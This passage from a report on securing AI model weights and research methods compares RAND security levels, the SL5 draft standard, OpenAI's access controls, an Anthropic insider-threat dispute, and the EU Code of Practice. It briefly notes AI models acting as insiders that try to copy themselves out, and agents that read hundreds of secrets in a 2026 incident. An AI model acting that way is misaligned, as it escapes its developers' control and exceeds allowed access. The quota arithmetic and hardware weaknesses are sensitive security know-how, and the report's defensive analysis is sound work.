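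RAND also rules out persistent access at level 3 and requires permissions to be renewed periodically. This is the closest its levels come to banning standing privilege. But RAND doesn't say how often permissions must be renewed, and a company that renewed them once a month could leave the researcher's devbox connected to the checkpoints for its entire 30 days.

### How much an output limit protects

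The experts also disagreed about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others called them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. RAND's own figures help show what such a limit can do.

RAND suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. A thief would need 1,000 months to remove a one-terabyte model through one account, or 20 months through all 50.

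Those times are too optimistic, as RAND recognises. A thief could store each weight with fewer bits and still have a model that works well, or take only the most useful part of the model. RAND advises companies to assume that the valuable content is at most a tenth of the file's size. On that assumption, one account would still take more than eight years, but 50 accounts would take only two months. The quota therefore protects strongly against one dishonest researcher but much less against an intruder who controls the whole research network.

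RAND also suggests, as an example, keeping total output below 1% of the model's size per year. Its example quota for a single researcher already exceeds that, at 1.2% of a one-terabyte model each year, so an operator would have to reduce the quota or accept a looser total. The quota is still far stricter than the export limit in the earlier example of submitted jobs, which let one researcher take out five gigabytes a day, about 150 times as much.

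### Where interactive work has to stop

At level 4, researchers can't use a remote notebook on the machines that hold the weights, because every connection to those machines must pass through special hardware that can't run arbitrary code and accepts only simple requests to use the model or, if necessary, to train it. Nobody may bring a laptop or phone near the machines. Changes to the code that handles these requests must be delayed, for example by 24 hours, so that several people have time to notice a malicious one.

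At level 5, security takes priority over keeping systems running. RAND's example is a rule against connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical production fault. An engineer with a stuck training run could use only the tools already on that network. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

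The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) within months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading developers falls short of SL5. The group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes a network with no outside connections. Inside it, smaller "weight enclaves" hold the protected models and everything that needs direct access to them.

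The draft has an unusually direct rule about notebooks and devboxes: "Interactive coding environments are prohibited within Weight Enclaves". Developers must test and cryptographically sign all code before it runs there. Elsewhere in the network, people can still write prototypes and run code that nobody has fully reviewed, and AI models can run their own experiments on confined machines with few privileges.

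This is close to the separation between exploratory work and checkpoints described earlier, but without the approved two-hour debugging session. Fine-tuning could continue through signed programs. Interpretability research would suffer more because Thiergart and colleagues place it inside the enclaves, where every new test would need newly signed code.

The rule makes more sense given the attackers the draft assumes, who are comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their main target is a company close to automating AI research. Each company would decide which of its models need this protection, so the ban on interactive coding would not have to cover every checkpoint. The draft also recognises that an AI model could act as an insider and try to copy itself out, but it leaves measures designed for that threat to later versions.

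The draft's acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief. It states that being named doesn't imply agreement with everything in the draft, and their inclusion doesn't commit either company to the ban.

### Sorting people and files by sensitivity

Fewer people need close supervision if a company knows which jobs and files are the most sensitive. Under the draft, the company would assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custodian of the weights. It would repeat background checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, would have to authorise operations on protected weights.

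A task force member, posting on Hacker News as luiscosio, describes the same framework as a way to label assets such as weights, training data and the tools AI agents use. Each label determines who can use the asset, where it can run, what the company must log and when a second person must take part.

For notebooks, labels on assets matter more than levels for staff, because the storage service checks the notebook's workload identity, not the user's background. A label on the checkpoint bucket would help if the company used it to decide which identities get access.

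The SL5 Task Force doubts that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a determined state. In a later text, it adds a second option, a formal partnership in which a government would investigate the staff. The task force considers this option stronger, but it depends on a government's cooperation and perhaps on new laws.

### Code and ideas on the devbox

A devbox with its checkpoints removed still holds the company's code and research notes. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's security levels to protect the methods that make models better or cheaper to train. They report that between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who stole the methods could skip years of work.

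Output limits do little to protect a method, because a new training technique may take only a few lines of code and an employee can give it away in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means reducing the number of places that hold an idea and the number of people who know all of it. On a research cluster, this could mean giving each devbox only the code for its own project. A coding agent with permission to search all of the company's code would undo much of the benefit.

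Their levels, like RAND's earlier ones, describe what protection would require but do not prescribe it. A company may reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. Level 3 adds formal data classification, network segmentation and an insider-threat programme, which an ordinary company could probably manage. The highest levels could restrict researchers' travel and communication, and the authors expect them to conflict with productivity more sharply than protecting weights does.

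### What OpenAI has described

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is a rare public account of how a leading developer controls researchers' access. OpenAI ran its research on Kubernetes in Microsoft's cloud. Its network blocked outgoing connections except to approved destinations, and some riskier tasks ran in containers with extra isolation.

OpenAI handled access requests through a service called AccessManager. Researchers needed approval from several people to use storage containing model weights, and permission for sensitive resources expired after a set time unless renewed. People who can't find the right role tend to ask for a broad one, so OpenAI also connected GPT-4 to the service to suggest narrower roles, and a person checked its suggestions.

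This is roughly just-in-time access, and it resembles RAND's rule against persistent access. But OpenAI doesn't say how long permissions lasted or how many people had them. It doesn't mention notebooks or devboxes either, so it isn't clear whether a pod running under its own service account also lost access when a user's permission expired. When research required exceptions, OpenAI allowed them and used other controls to compensate.

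The account dates from June 2024, and the July 2026 incident is a reason to be cautious about relying on it. OpenAI had written that only authorised users and workloads could retrieve secrets, yet its own agents read hundreds of them. OpenAI may have changed its systems since 2024, or the agents may have found an exception, but outsiders can't tell which. OpenAI says that a leading consultancy tested the research environment before the 2024 account appeared, but doesn't name the firm or give its results.

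Other developers publish even less about researchers' sessions. Anthropic's job notice for its development environments contains no commitment, and Google's 2024 account of its internal controls is about production services. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on models that companies use internally, argues that leading developers' security doesn't match the capabilities of those models and warns that a model could itself become an insider threat.

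### The dispute over Anthropic's commitment

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing powerful models, Anthropic promised to be highly protected against most attempts to steal the weights of models that need its "ASL-3" standard. The version at issue in the dispute excluded theft by "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access.

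A critic argued in a public online exchange that Anthropic was probably breaking the promise. Anthropic runs its models in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where managers and executives can get physical access to the machines. The critic thought a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could extract the weights. The promise covered these managers and executives unless they counted as sophisticated insiders, and the critic thought Anthropic couldn't stop them. Counting them as sophisticated insiders would make the exclusion much wider than most readers would expect.

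An Anthropic employee replied that the exclusion was meant for people with authorised access to the weights, but didn't know why the policy's wording was broader. On that reading, data-centre staff without that authorisation were among the attackers Anthropic had promised to resist. The employee had the impression that Anthropic met its standard against them, but hadn't seen all the details of how it vetted its partners' security.

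Another participant defended the cloud companies. Amazon designed its servers so that no employee can log in and read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that design. The critic replied that this leaves open what someone could do with the hardware itself.

The critic has some support on that narrower point. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing in GPUs, which isolates data in a protected part of the hardware while a program uses it, did not defend against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues report that commercial chips are still not designed to resist such attacks. This doesn't show that a data-centre manager could steal Anthropic's weights in practice, since guards, cameras and colleagues are also obstacles. Neither side had the evidence to settle the matter, and they still disagreed at the end of the exchange.

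For notebook servers and devboxes, the exclusion of sophisticated insiders matters more than the argument about data centres. On either reading of the definition, a researcher with authorised access to checkpoints from a devbox is a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic had not promised to stop that researcher from stealing them. The promise would still seem to cover an outsider who stole the researcher's login, although the storage service might receive exactly the same requests in both cases.

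### Rules that bind developers

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a legal requirement. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to METR (2025), signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, a term the Code defines as going beyond best practice. This is a high standard, but it doesn't specify what a researcher's notebook may access.

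METR has written a sample framework to show how a company might meet the Code, though a company could sign the Code and choose different measures. The framework includes encrypting the weights of unreleased models, limiting unmonitored internal access to them, and taking measures against insider threats. The limit on internal access would cover a notebook that can read checkpoints. A company could respond by removing the notebook's access or by monitoring it, but monitoring would leave the standing privilege in place.

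Recommendations may still gain force through the Code, because a company that must go beyond best practice needs some idea of what that is. RAND's levels could serve as a reference, as could the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, which recommends starting from the US government's controls for high-impact systems and treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system. If regulators came to regard RAND's third level as ordinary good practice, a signatory would find it hard to defend devboxes with permanent read access to its best models.

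METR's sample also provides for independent assessments before and after a model goes on the market. These could let outsiders check developers' claims about themselves, but only if the assessors examine the research cluster as well as the written policy, because a forgotten devbox can still be running under last year's role even when the policy requires permissions to expire.
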